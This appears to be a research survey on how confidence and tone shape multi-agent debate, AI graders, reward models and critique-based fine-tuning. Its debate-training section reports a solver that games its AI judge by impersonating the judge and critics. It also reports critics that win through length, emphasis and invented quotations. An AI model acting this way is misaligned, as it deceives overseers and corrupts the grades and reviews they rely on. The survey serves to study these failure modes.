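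Confidence can change this if each vote counts in proportion to the confidence behind it. Suppose 60% of answers are correct, with an average confidence of 8 out of 10 for correct answers and 5 for wrong ones. The correct answer then receives

(0.6 × 8) / (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5) ≈ 71%

of the weighted vote, and beliefs drift toward it. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the share stays at 60%. If the wrong answers carry the higher confidence, it falls to 48%, and debate makes matters worse. Zhu and colleagues prove that debate improves accuracy on average when higher confidence goes with correctness. The raw scores in Lin and Hooi's experiment failed that condition after one round of debate.

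The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in two steps. First, they rewarded each model for accurate confidence. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the reward is log *w* for a correct answer and log(1 − *w*) for a wrong one, where *w* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. For example, a model that states 90% scores −0.11 if right and −2.30 if wrong. A model scores highest on average by stating its true chance of being right. On hard questions, this training reduced the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy from 25.7 to 16.7 percentage points, and Qwen's from 21.7 to 15.3.

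In the second step, the models learned to revise their answers after reading other agents' answers and confidence scores, and were rewarded for both correctness and calibration. The table compares debate among five copies of each model. Both trained versions began with a deliberately varied set of first answers, but only one received the confidence reward.

| Model and test | Untrained debate | Majority vote, no debate | Trained without confidence reward | Trained with confidence reward |
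|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 84.7% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 72.7% | 80.8% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 72.7% | 76.4% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 85.0% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Llama, MMLU | 68.0% | 71.1% | 70.0% | 71.3% |

Untrained debate did worse than a simple vote in all six comparisons. The confidence reward clearly helped Qwen on the first two tests, but it added little for Llama, which did almost as well when trained on correctness alone. The results suggest that models can learn to use confidence sensibly, at least when it is a number and training has already made it more accurate, but they don't show that the same models would learn to handle confident prose.

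### Rewarding "I agree" and "convinced"

During the second step, the agents took a shortcut by writing only a final answer, without engaging with one another's reasoning or confidence scores. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases that suggest engagement, including "I agree", "convinced", "but I think" and "skeptical". This reward had a weight of 5, compared with 10 for a correct answer and 3 for calibrated confidence.

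Such a reward could plausibly teach models to appear persuaded, though the paper didn't test this. The reward depends only on whether a phrase is present, so an agent could settle on an answer without being influenced by its peers' arguments, add "I am convinced by the other agents" and still receive the bonus. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, so the bonus favours responses that contain the phrases until nearly all of them do. By then, the word "convinced" would no longer be evidence that another agent's argument had persuaded the model.

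Even an empty phrase like "I agree" could affect the debate, because other agents read it in the next round and might take it as a sign of support for an answer. It might also influence the agent that writes it, since the models write their reasoning before their final answer, and the most natural continuation of "I agree with agent 2" is agent 2's answer. In that case the reward would teach models to defer as well as to sound deferential.

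The effect may not be large, because the list includes phrases of disagreement, so an agent can earn the bonus without yielding, and a correct answer is still worth twice as much as the bonus. None of the main comparisons in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* isolates the phrase reward. A simple check would be to count how often agents that write "convinced" have changed their answer since the previous round, with and without the reward. Counting changed answers is better than counting phrases because Lee found that OLMo-2 often wrote "You're right" while keeping its answer.

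### Training debaters to win before a judge

Judged debate creates the opposite pressure, because a debater that concedes loses. Whether training debaters to win also produces better answers depends on how researchers measure improvement. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines two measures. A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks the answer it defends, averaged over both sides of each question. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer when two copies of the same debater argue. A debater could become more persuasive and beat its older versions without making the judge any more accurate.

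*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they already believed, which fits the hope that honesty has an advantage in debate. But they could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when they defended the opposite view.

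In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to solve competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The solver and critic shared the same weights, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. The accuracy of the trained model's answers peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for training on an answer key.

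The bigger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It adopted authoritative language and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the solver showed neither habit late in training, and its accuracy held up. In this experiment, debate therefore improved the trained model's answers as well as its ability to persuade.

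However, the critic's manner got worse during training. It often conceded early on but rarely did later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. With no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. A 150-word limit largely prevented this, but the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language. When the judge was weakened further, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations against the critic, although the extra turn made the judge more reliable in this case.

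These changes are in the trained weights, and they show that rewards from a judge can make a critic assertive without anyone asking for it. The researchers did not vary tone separately, so the emphasis may have helped the critic win or may only have accompanied its bluffs. Either way, a critic trained like this would be a poor choice for a critique-and-revise loop, where a reviser might accept its forceful objections without checking them.

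The paper also found signs that learning to persuade a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does. It suggests this is because a judge's weaknesses may be the same across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a style that impresses the judge on a small part of the training data could spread to many other questions.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute for training that takes less compute. It sampled many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions only to please the judge raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. The main analysis covered only 28 questions,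 so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result gives developers little reason to reward a critic for persuasiveness if a prompted critic already provides most of the benefit.

The critic's knowledge seems to matter more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate on programming and logic tasks helped only when the critic was better than the judge alone at recognising correct answers. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals made no difference to the verdict. All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. On questions of value or advice, a judge has less to check an argument against, and assertive wording may have more influence.

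Debate is also limited by the judge's ability to learn from it, which differed between humans and weaker AI models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The paper's debaters were told to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, to treat winning as the primary objective and never to concede. Under such rules, a debater may hold its position to the end without any confidence in it.

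## Whether AI graders reward confident wording

A model trained with RLAIF doesn't usually see what its grader writes, so grading can change the model's tone only through the wording the grader rewards.

### From a preference to a trained tone

Suppose a model answers a question twice, once with "The answer is Lima" and once with "I think the answer is Lima". The grader picks the plain version 60% of the time. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, usually by assuming that

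P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. A 60% preference means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the reward model learns to score plain wording higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Reinforcement learning then pushes the learner toward higher scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β).

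With β = 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of plain wording by 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that hedged half its answers before training would hedge fewer than 2% of them afterward. Real training usually stops well short of this, but it can still turn a grader's mild preference into a strong habit in the model. The model also stops hedging when it has good reason to doubt its answer, because this grader penalizes "I think" whether the answer is right or wrong.

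Developers sometimes choose an AI grader's preference about tone, for example with principles that penalize preachy answers. Such a preference can also arise unintentionally, as when a maths solver trained against a single AI judge gradually began using authoritative language.

### A bias against doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the source of overconfident wording in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score the openings of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with a marker of certainty ("I'm certain it's") scored 0.82, and openings with a marker of doubt ("I think it's") scored −1.86. These replies stopped before naming a city, so the gaps may differ for complete answers.

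The preference data behind the reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Markers of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Markers of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The annotators were therefore biased against doubt but not in favour of explicit certainty.

Some of that bias may be reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to answer four-option questions and express their confidence, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. A grader that can't check an answer has some reason to mark down a hedged one.

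The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. The base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more markers of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF used more markers of certainty. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat versions. These comparisons are evidence about trained weights, though the versions may differ in other ways too. The reward model scored plain statements above marked ones, but most of the prompts asked for some expression of confidence, and among marked answers it scored certainty higher. This may explain why RLHF favoured markers of certainty.

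In a test, 25 people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with markers of certainty. A grader that prefers plain answers therefore also rewards wording that readers take as confident.

### Judges that prefer neutral wording

AI judges show a similar order of preference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them on 823 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o added markers to the answers, and people checked that the wording was natural and that it was still clear which answer was right. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

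| Judge | Both plain | Right answer certain, wrong one plain | Right answer hedged, wrong one plain | Right answer hedged, wrong one certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

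Adding a marker of certainty to the right answer made every judge less likely to choose it. A marker of doubt had a larger effect, and Llama 3 8B then chose the unmarked wrong answer more often than not. Judges were slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer with a marker of certainty than an unmarked one.

More capable judges were less affected in this test, but GPT-4o was more vulnerable in another, where judges marked one answer at a time and were given a reference answer. It accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. Some of the hedges were close to refusals, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", so the judge may have been reacting to more than tone. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers (88.5%) than the plain ones (86.5%).

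Human judges who also had the reference answers were almost unaffected by the wording. They correctly judged 87.3% of plain answers, 87.3% of answers with markers of certainty and 87.0% of hedged answers. People may therefore penalize doubt mainly when they have no other way to check an answer.

The bias can outweigh a real difference in quality. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added markers of doubt to GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

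### What newer reward models do

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, confirmed the bias against answers that express doubt in newer reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. They also tested whether a user's wrong suggestion could change a model's ranking on questions where it otherwise ranked the right answer first.

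| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Loss after correction | Preferred the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 30.8% |

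The first row shows the model that Zhou and colleagues tested. It has the smallest penalty for doubt, but that doesn't show the bias has grown in newer models, because on some of these tasks the old model does little better than chance and so has less accuracy to lose.

The penalty also hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K problems, the four newer models preferred the direct version of a right answer at least 99.9% of the time when they could identify it as right, and at least 99.4% of the time when they couldn't. The AllenAI model did better on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong options, where it preferred direct wording 84.6% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 23.5% when it couldn't.

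Fein and colleagues removed most of the bias without retraining. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train a learner on the corrected scores, so the size of the effect on its wording is unknown.

Other results seem to show a bias toward certainty, contrary to the earlier 2024 findings. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence versions higher, even when the benchmark labelled the answer the worse of a pair. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a later study that found a bias toward high certainty in both a reward model and a model trained with direct preference optimization, a method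 that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The confidence-score test is consistent with the earlier ranking because it compared high confidence only with low confidence, not with a plain answer.

The human evidence has also become less clear. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI annotator to identify which of two responses showed more of a given trait, then compared its choices with votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' responses. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no link between the trait and the votes. More confident statements scored 0.10, close to the 0.11 for factual correctness, while admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. These are correlations, and the confident responses may also have been better in other ways. A plainly worded response can also count as the more confident of two, so people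 may like a confident manner without liking explicit claims of certainty.

AI graders may exaggerate some human tastes in style. On another dataset, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured formal language more strongly (0.17) than human annotators did (0.10 to 0.13 across four groups of annotations).

For a critique loop, the last column of the reward-model table may matter more than the penalty for doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models often scored that answer above the one they would otherwise have ranked first. If a grader treated a critic's objection like a user's message, it might reward a reviser for giving in to false criticism, though Fein and colleagues did not test critiques. Their correction also failed for this bias, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong.

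### Rewarding critics for the revisions that follow

Critics can also learn their manner from a grader's preferences. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* introduced Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO) in June 2025, which rewards a critic based on the revisions its critiques lead to. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that wrote the answer produces five revisions for each critique. A judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, compares each revision with the original in both orders. The critic's reward, called critique utility, is the share of comparisons the revisions win, with a tie counting as half a win.

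The training target has the same form as before:

new probability of a critique ∝ old probability × e^(utility/β).

The paper sets β to 0.1. If revisions win 90% of comparisons after one critique and 70% after another, the training objective is to multiply the odds of the first critique relative to the second by e², or about 7.4.

This reward doesn't mention tone. The paper compares RCO with a method that prompts a judge to choose between two critiques using six criteria, including tone. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, that method lowered critique utility from 75.8% to 72.9%, while RCO raised it to 84.3%. Since the judge weighed all six criteria together, the experiment can't show whether selecting for tone helped or hurt.

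A critique that looks better does not always lead to a better revision. On question answering, human evaluators preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained critic's by 42.5% to 22.5%, and the rest were ties. But they preferred the revisions based on the untrained critic's critiques by 42.5% to 37.5%. Each comparison covered only 40 answers, so the small reversal could be due to chance.

### When compliance pays better than accuracy

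RCO could still teach a critic to sound firm if firm critiques persuade the reviser more often. Suppose the reviser follows a critique with probability *f* and otherwise leaves the answer unchanged, which the judge scores as a tie. If the judge prefers the revision with probability *g* when the reviser follows the critique, then

utility = *fg* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 1/2 + *f*(*g* − 1/2).

If *g* is above one half, the critic gets more reward when the reviser complies more often. The table compares two styles of critique. In each row, following a correct critique improves the answer and following a wrong one makes it worse. The perfect judge always picks the better answer. The flawed judge also picks the revision in 60% of cases where a wrong critique has made the answer worse, perhaps because the revision is more detailed.

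| Style | Critiques that are right | Critiques the reviser follows | Utility, perfect judge | Utility, flawed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | 90% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Firm | 70% | 90% | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The perfect judge scores the more accurate style slightly higher, but the flawed judge clearly favours the firm one. Even a perfect judge can reward firmness over accuracy. If 80% of the firm critiques were right, their utility would rise to 0.77, but they would spoil 18 of every 100 answers, compared with 5 for the tentative critiques.

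RCO's prompts make the reviser likely to comply with the critic. They describe the critic as "an impartial judge" or an expert, and ask for a revision that follows its suggestions. Most of the critic's prompts also ask it to find problems. If the original answer is already right, a critic that truthfully reports no fault may receive a reward of only about one half. It can get a higher reward by suggesting needless additions that the judge prefers. For question answering, the judge has no reference answer, and its instructions tell it to consider qualities including depth, creativity and level of detail. The maths judge has a reference answer, which should reduce the reward for false criticism.

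Results on questions with known answers suggest that the critic learned more than persuasion from RCO. Accuracy after revision on GSM8K was 58.1% with the untrained Llama 3 8B critic and 71.0% with the RCO version. On MMLU it rose from 59.4% to 67.7%. The trained critic also improved at choosing the better of two answers, from 69.7% to 77.6% on the original RewardBench, which involves no reviser to persuade.

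But the paper doesn't report false flips and corrections separately, so the trained critic may have caused more of both. Complying with the critic also carried fairly little risk in these tests, because the models had answered only 42.1% of the GSM8K questions and 52.5% of the MMLU questions correctly before revision. At those levels, revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the correction rate is about 0.7 times the false-flip rate on GSM8K and 1.1 times on MMLU. A more accurate model needs a much higher ratio.

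To tell an accurate critic from a persuasive one, researchers could rewrite the trained critic's comments in a fixed tone, remove the expert label from the reviser's prompt, and measure both rates again. If the critic had learned mainly to find faults, most of the gain in corrections should remain. Researchers could also give the reviser deliberately false critiques of right answers, in firm and tentative versions. If the firm versions earned a utility above one half, the judge would be rewarding compliance with false criticism. Training critics first to tell right answers from wrong ones could make such criticism rarer, but it would not remove the reward for firm wording.

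## What passes from a critique into the trained weights

The ways a critique can enter training differ in their loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Below, *x* is a question, *y*₀ is the model's first answer, *c* is the critique, and *y*₁ is the revised answer. The notation π(*b* | *a*) means the probability that the model assigns to text *b* given text *a*.

Four training routes use these texts in different ways.

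| Training route | What the model reads | What it learns to produce | What tone could leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | Question | Revised answer | Errors and habits of style in the revisions |
| Fine-tuning on critiques | Question and first answer | Critique | The critic's manner |
| Reinforcement learning over the conversation | Question, first answer and critique | Both answers, according to their rewards | A learned response to the critic's tone |
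| Distilling guided answers | Question | Revised answer, according to its reward | Habits of style, with fewer errors |

### Fine-tuning on revised answers

The simplest loss is

−log π(*y*₁ | *x*),

which falls as the model becomes more likely to give the revised answer straight away. The critique-and-revise stage of Constitutional AI works like this. Since *c* doesn't appear in the loss, tone matters only where it changes the revision.

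False flips are the most worrying changes because the training target contradicts an answer the model had got right by itself. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models to assert false facts, with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) removed from the training data. It then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to measure how strongly each model still represented the true fact. Every model asserted the falsehood, but the models that still represented the truth most strongly also showed the most misaligned behaviour. This is a correlation, and a model that gives in to a critic may not have been sure of its first answer. Still, a critique loop that keeps its false flips may train the model on some statements it internally represents as false.

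A critic that keeps making the same mistake could do more damage than one that makes scattered mistakes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents per false fact, mixed with ordinary web text. The model then used plausible falsehoods in related tasks and defended them through four rounds of argument with another model. Flagrant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, were easier to dislodge. A few hundred unrelated false flips are much weaker training than those documents, but a stern critic that enforces one wrong rule on thousands of answers is closer to them.

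### Fine-tuning on the critique itself

A model can also learn to write the critique:

−log π(*c* | *x*, *y*₀).

Here the model learns the critic's stock phrases along with its explanations.

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained three 7B models in this way. They took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers, mostly on mathematics and science, and had GPT-4o criticise each answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on the original answers, on answers GPT-4o had judged correct, and on answers GPT-4o wrote. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, where the models solved problems without reading or writing critiques.

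| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best version trained on answers | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Learning to criticise answers therefore made the models better at producing them. The critic's ability mattered too. Qwen2.5-Math reached 52.0% instead of 57.1% when the critiques came from the weaker GPT-4o mini. The content view predicts this drop, although the two critics may also have differed in manner.

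GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so the models practised approving answers as well as criticising them. The training involved no revision, so they never practised yielding to criticism. If this kind of training passes on a critic's tone, the model will most likely sound like the critic when it judges other work. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and instruction-following, but not tone.

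### An agent that learns to explain its mistakes

Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning, which Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026, puts the critique in the training target and a notice of the mistake in the context. The learner is a multi-turn agent, either a customer-service assistant for an airline and a shop (τ²-Bench) or a shopper in a simulated online store (WebShop). A critic, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every action with access to information the learner lacks, such as the correct actions and the success criteria. When it finds a mistake, it writes a one-sentence critique and a corrected action.

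If the critic approves an action, the learner trains to repeat it. If the critic rejects it, the mistaken action stays in the conversation and a fixed message follows in the user's role: "The coach flagged the action you just took as a mistake." The message asks for an explanation and a better action, and the learner trains to write the critic's explanation followed by the corrected action. The loss is

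−Σ *w* log π(target | context),

where *w* is 1 after a mistake and 0.1 for a correct action. When Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the learners, trained without any correct actions, its success rate on τ²-Bench fell from 60.3% to 53.2%.

The researchers compared the full method with versions that leave something out. The last column averages the published success rates over four learners and both environments.

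| Version | What the learner reads after a mistake | What it trains to produce | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 42.8% |
| Action distillation | Conversation without the mistake | Corrected action | 51.2% |
| Correction only | Conversation, mistake and coach's message | Corrected action | 52.5% |
| Critique only | Conversation, mistake and coach's message | Critique | 57.4% |
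| Full method | Conversation, mistake and coach's message | Critique and corrected action | 59.5% |

The full method beat action distillation in all eight cases, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Much of that average comes from Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on WebShop, and the average over the other seven cases is 5.6 points. The critique-only version beat the correction-only version in every case, even though it never trained on a corrected action after a mistake. The agents saw no coach's messages during testing, so training on the critiques had changed how they acted even without criticism.

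The critic's knowledge had a large effect. When the critic lacked the privileged information, the three smaller learners' average success on τ²-Bench fell by 7.5 points. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions with minimal ones, while keeping the information, lowered it by only about 2.7 points. Critiques from an uninformed critic were sometimes worse than no critiques. Gemma 4 E4B reached 44.7% with them, compared with 49.7% when it trained only on an informed critic's corrected actions.

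The method still helped when Gemma 4 31B criticised its own work with privileged information, though the gain over action distillation was only 2.7 points on τ²-Bench and 1.4 on WebShop. A second round of training raised every learner's score on WebShop but lowered two of the four scores on τ²-Bench. The method also gave Nemotron a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than either the untrained model or imitation of the critic's own behaviour, with an advantage of about 5 points on new tasks.

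This training could plausibly teach deference. The coach's message appears only after actions that the critic judged wrong, and the response the learner trains on is always to agree, explain the mistake and do something else. The learner also trains on correct actions, but no objection follows those, so the data contain no examples of rejecting a mistaken objection. The system prompt adds an authority cue by calling the reviewer "a privileged coach".

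The critic can also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues found that it tended to flag nearly every step unless they also asked it whether the step mattered to the outcome. When it flags a sound action, the learner is trained to acknowledge an error it didn't make. These false flags are probably more common when the critic lacks privileged information, which might explain part of the 7.5-point loss.

The paper does not test whether this training makes the model more deferential. It measures task success when no one objects, which the training clearly improves. The model may also have learned to agree only with messages in the coach's exact form, in which case it might respond differently to an ordinary user who says "that's wrong."

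The critiques are written in the first person, as in "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation", so another model's verdict becomes the learner's own admission. Zeng and colleagues chose this format for convenience and did not compare it with others, but it may affect what the model learns. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that training on such reactions shifted six open models toward the underlying beliefs by 14 to 23 points, even on levels of the test that the training had not covered. A model that writes thousands of admissions of error might come to expect its own actions to be wrong, but nobody has checked this for critique training.

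### Reinforcement learning with the critique in the conversation

Reinforcement learning can cover the whole exchange. The model answers, reads the critique and answers again, and training maximises the expected total reward,

E[*R*(*y*₀) + *R*(*y*₁)],

where *y*₁ comes from π(· | *x*, *y*₀, *c*). The critique is part of what the model reads when it produces *y*₁, so training can directly strengthen or weaken its response to a firm tone.

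What a model learns from a critique's tone depends on how well tone predicts the model's errors during training. Suppose that a model can't check an objection, that each question has two possible answers, and that firm objections are right 75% of the time. Always switching after a firm objection gets an average reward of 0.75 and never switching gets 0.25, so training favours switching. That habit is sensible with this critic, but if the model later meets a firm critic that is right 40% of the time, it will defer to a critic that is usually wrong. If firm objections had been right only 40% of the time during training, the model would have learned to keep its answers.

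Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in two-turn conversations of this kind, with a much larger Qwen3 model as the critic, in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. In most of their runs, an attempt ended once the answer was good enough, so on problems with right and wrong answers the critic gave feedback only on wrong ones. Changing the answer was therefore never a mistake. As in the work with the coach, the data contain no false objections to resist.

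The researchers wanted better first answers, since most users don't supply critiques. Reinforcement learning over the conversation was usually no better for this than ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. On logic puzzles about who is lying, it brought first-answer accuracy to 35.2%, while the ordinary method reached 37.3%. A puzzle about grids of zeros and ones was an exception, with 95.0% accuracy compared with 12.5% for the ordinary method. In most tasks, then, the critique mainly taught the model how to respond to critiques, and any effect of tone would also be found in those responses.

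### ReLook: training on the critic's wording

When a critique is part of the conversation, developers normally exclude its words from the reward update because another model wrote them. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also excludes them, but describes an optional loss that trains the model on the critic's wording.

ReLook trains models to write web pages. A critic that can process images, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, receives screenshots of each page, scores it and suggests improvements. The extra loss measures, at each word of the critique, how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the critic's:

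average of KL(critic's probabilities ‖ model's probabilities).

KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The KL loss, with a default weight of 0.1, is meant to transfer the critic's "feedback style" so that the model can review its own pages after the developers remove the critic. Matching the critic's probabilities teaches the model more about manner than copying the text does, because the model also learns how likely the critic was to use other wording, such as "slightly off" instead of "wrong".

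The model, trained from Qwen2.5 7B, scored 27.88 out of 100 on a set of 300 web tasks with the critic's help and 25.44 without it. The untrained model scored 21.59, and plain reinforcement learning with the same visual scores reached 24.89. The trained model therefore lost most of its advantage over plain reinforcement learning when it worked without the critic. The paper's breakdown of what helped does not include the wording loss, so its effect is unknown. The tone of the model's reviews of its own work is also unknown.

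ReLook accepts a revision during training only if it scores higher than every earlier version. The model gets up to ten tries, after which the exchange ends with the best version so far. Accepting only improvements keeps harmful revisions out of the data, but it also means that feedback is always followed by a successful change. Li and colleagues had first tried penalising revisions that made a page worse, but the model then requested feedback less often, which avoided the penalty without teaching it to tell good advice from bad.

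### Distilling the guided answer

Song and colleagues' main remedy was to train the model to give the guided answer without the guidance. This is distillation, with the critique-guided model as the teacher and the same model without a critique as the student. Each revised answer contributes

−*A* log π(*y*₁ | *x*), with *A* = *R*(*y*₁) − *b*,

where *b* is the average reward of the model's first answers to that question.

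Suppose six of eight first answers are right, so *b* is 0.75. A correct revision then gets a weight of +0.25, and a wrong one gets −0.75, which makes the model less likely to give that answer. If all eight first answers were right, a wrong revision would get −1 and a correct one 0. Plain fine-tuning on unfiltered revisions gives every revision a weight of 1, right or wrong. The weighted loss therefore protects training much better against a critic that spoils correct answers. But it does not teach the model to resist such a critic, because it changes how the model answers when no critique is present.

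A critic's influence on style can still reach the trained weights. To cancel it, training would weight each revised answer by π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π(*y*₁ | *x*, *y*₀, *c*), the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. Suppose the model hedges half of its correct answers without a critique and only 10% of them after a stern one. The hedged answers get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the plain ones 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, which restores the even split. With full correction, the expected update would be the same whatever the critic wrote.

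In long answers, these ratios multiply over many words and become unstable, so Song and colleagues left them out and got better results. The model then trains on answers in the proportions the critic produced. In the example, 90% of the correct answers would be plain, and the model would learn to hedge less even though hedging had nothing to do with whether an answer was right.

The researchers also tested a third method, which combines reinforcement learning over the conversation with a loss for predicting the critique. The table gives the accuracy of first answers without any critique.

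| Task | Untrained | Single answers | Conversation | Distillation | Conversation and predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is lying | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Grid puzzle | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Maths problems (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

In a further test, the team replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. Distillation gave clearly worse results on both the lying puzzles and the maths problems. This is good evidence that the content of a critique, beyond its verdict, affects what passes into the trained weights. The researchers did not vary tone, so the test provides no evidence about its effect.

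A model trained to predict critiques can also critique and revise its own answers, and doing so for up to five rounds improved them. If the model had learned to write harsh critiques, it would also direct them at its own correct answers.

### Tone as a learned sign of reliability

A different mechanism could let tone influence how much a model learns from a text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) reports the closest known example, an experiment that used meaningless tags instead of tones.

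Researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, in two stages. The first stage contained questions and answers about the aliases, together with separate statements that said who each alias was. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one for statements that agreed with the answers and the other for statements that contradicted them. For example, a statement that "xyz" was Cleopatra agreed with answers that described xyz as a queen.

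The second stage contained only statements about new aliases, again with the two strings. When the researchers then asked questions about these aliases, the model answered better if the statement had carried the string that had marked reliable statements in the first stage. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the strings differently, so the first stage had changed how much the model absorbed from later text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning.

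The researchers found that after the first stage, learning a statement with the reliable string pushed the weights in a direction more similar to learning the matching answers. They don't know what causes this greater similarity, but it could explain the effect, because later statements with that string would then improve the answers as a by-product. The effect weakened as they processed more examples per update, though the model's general performance fell too.

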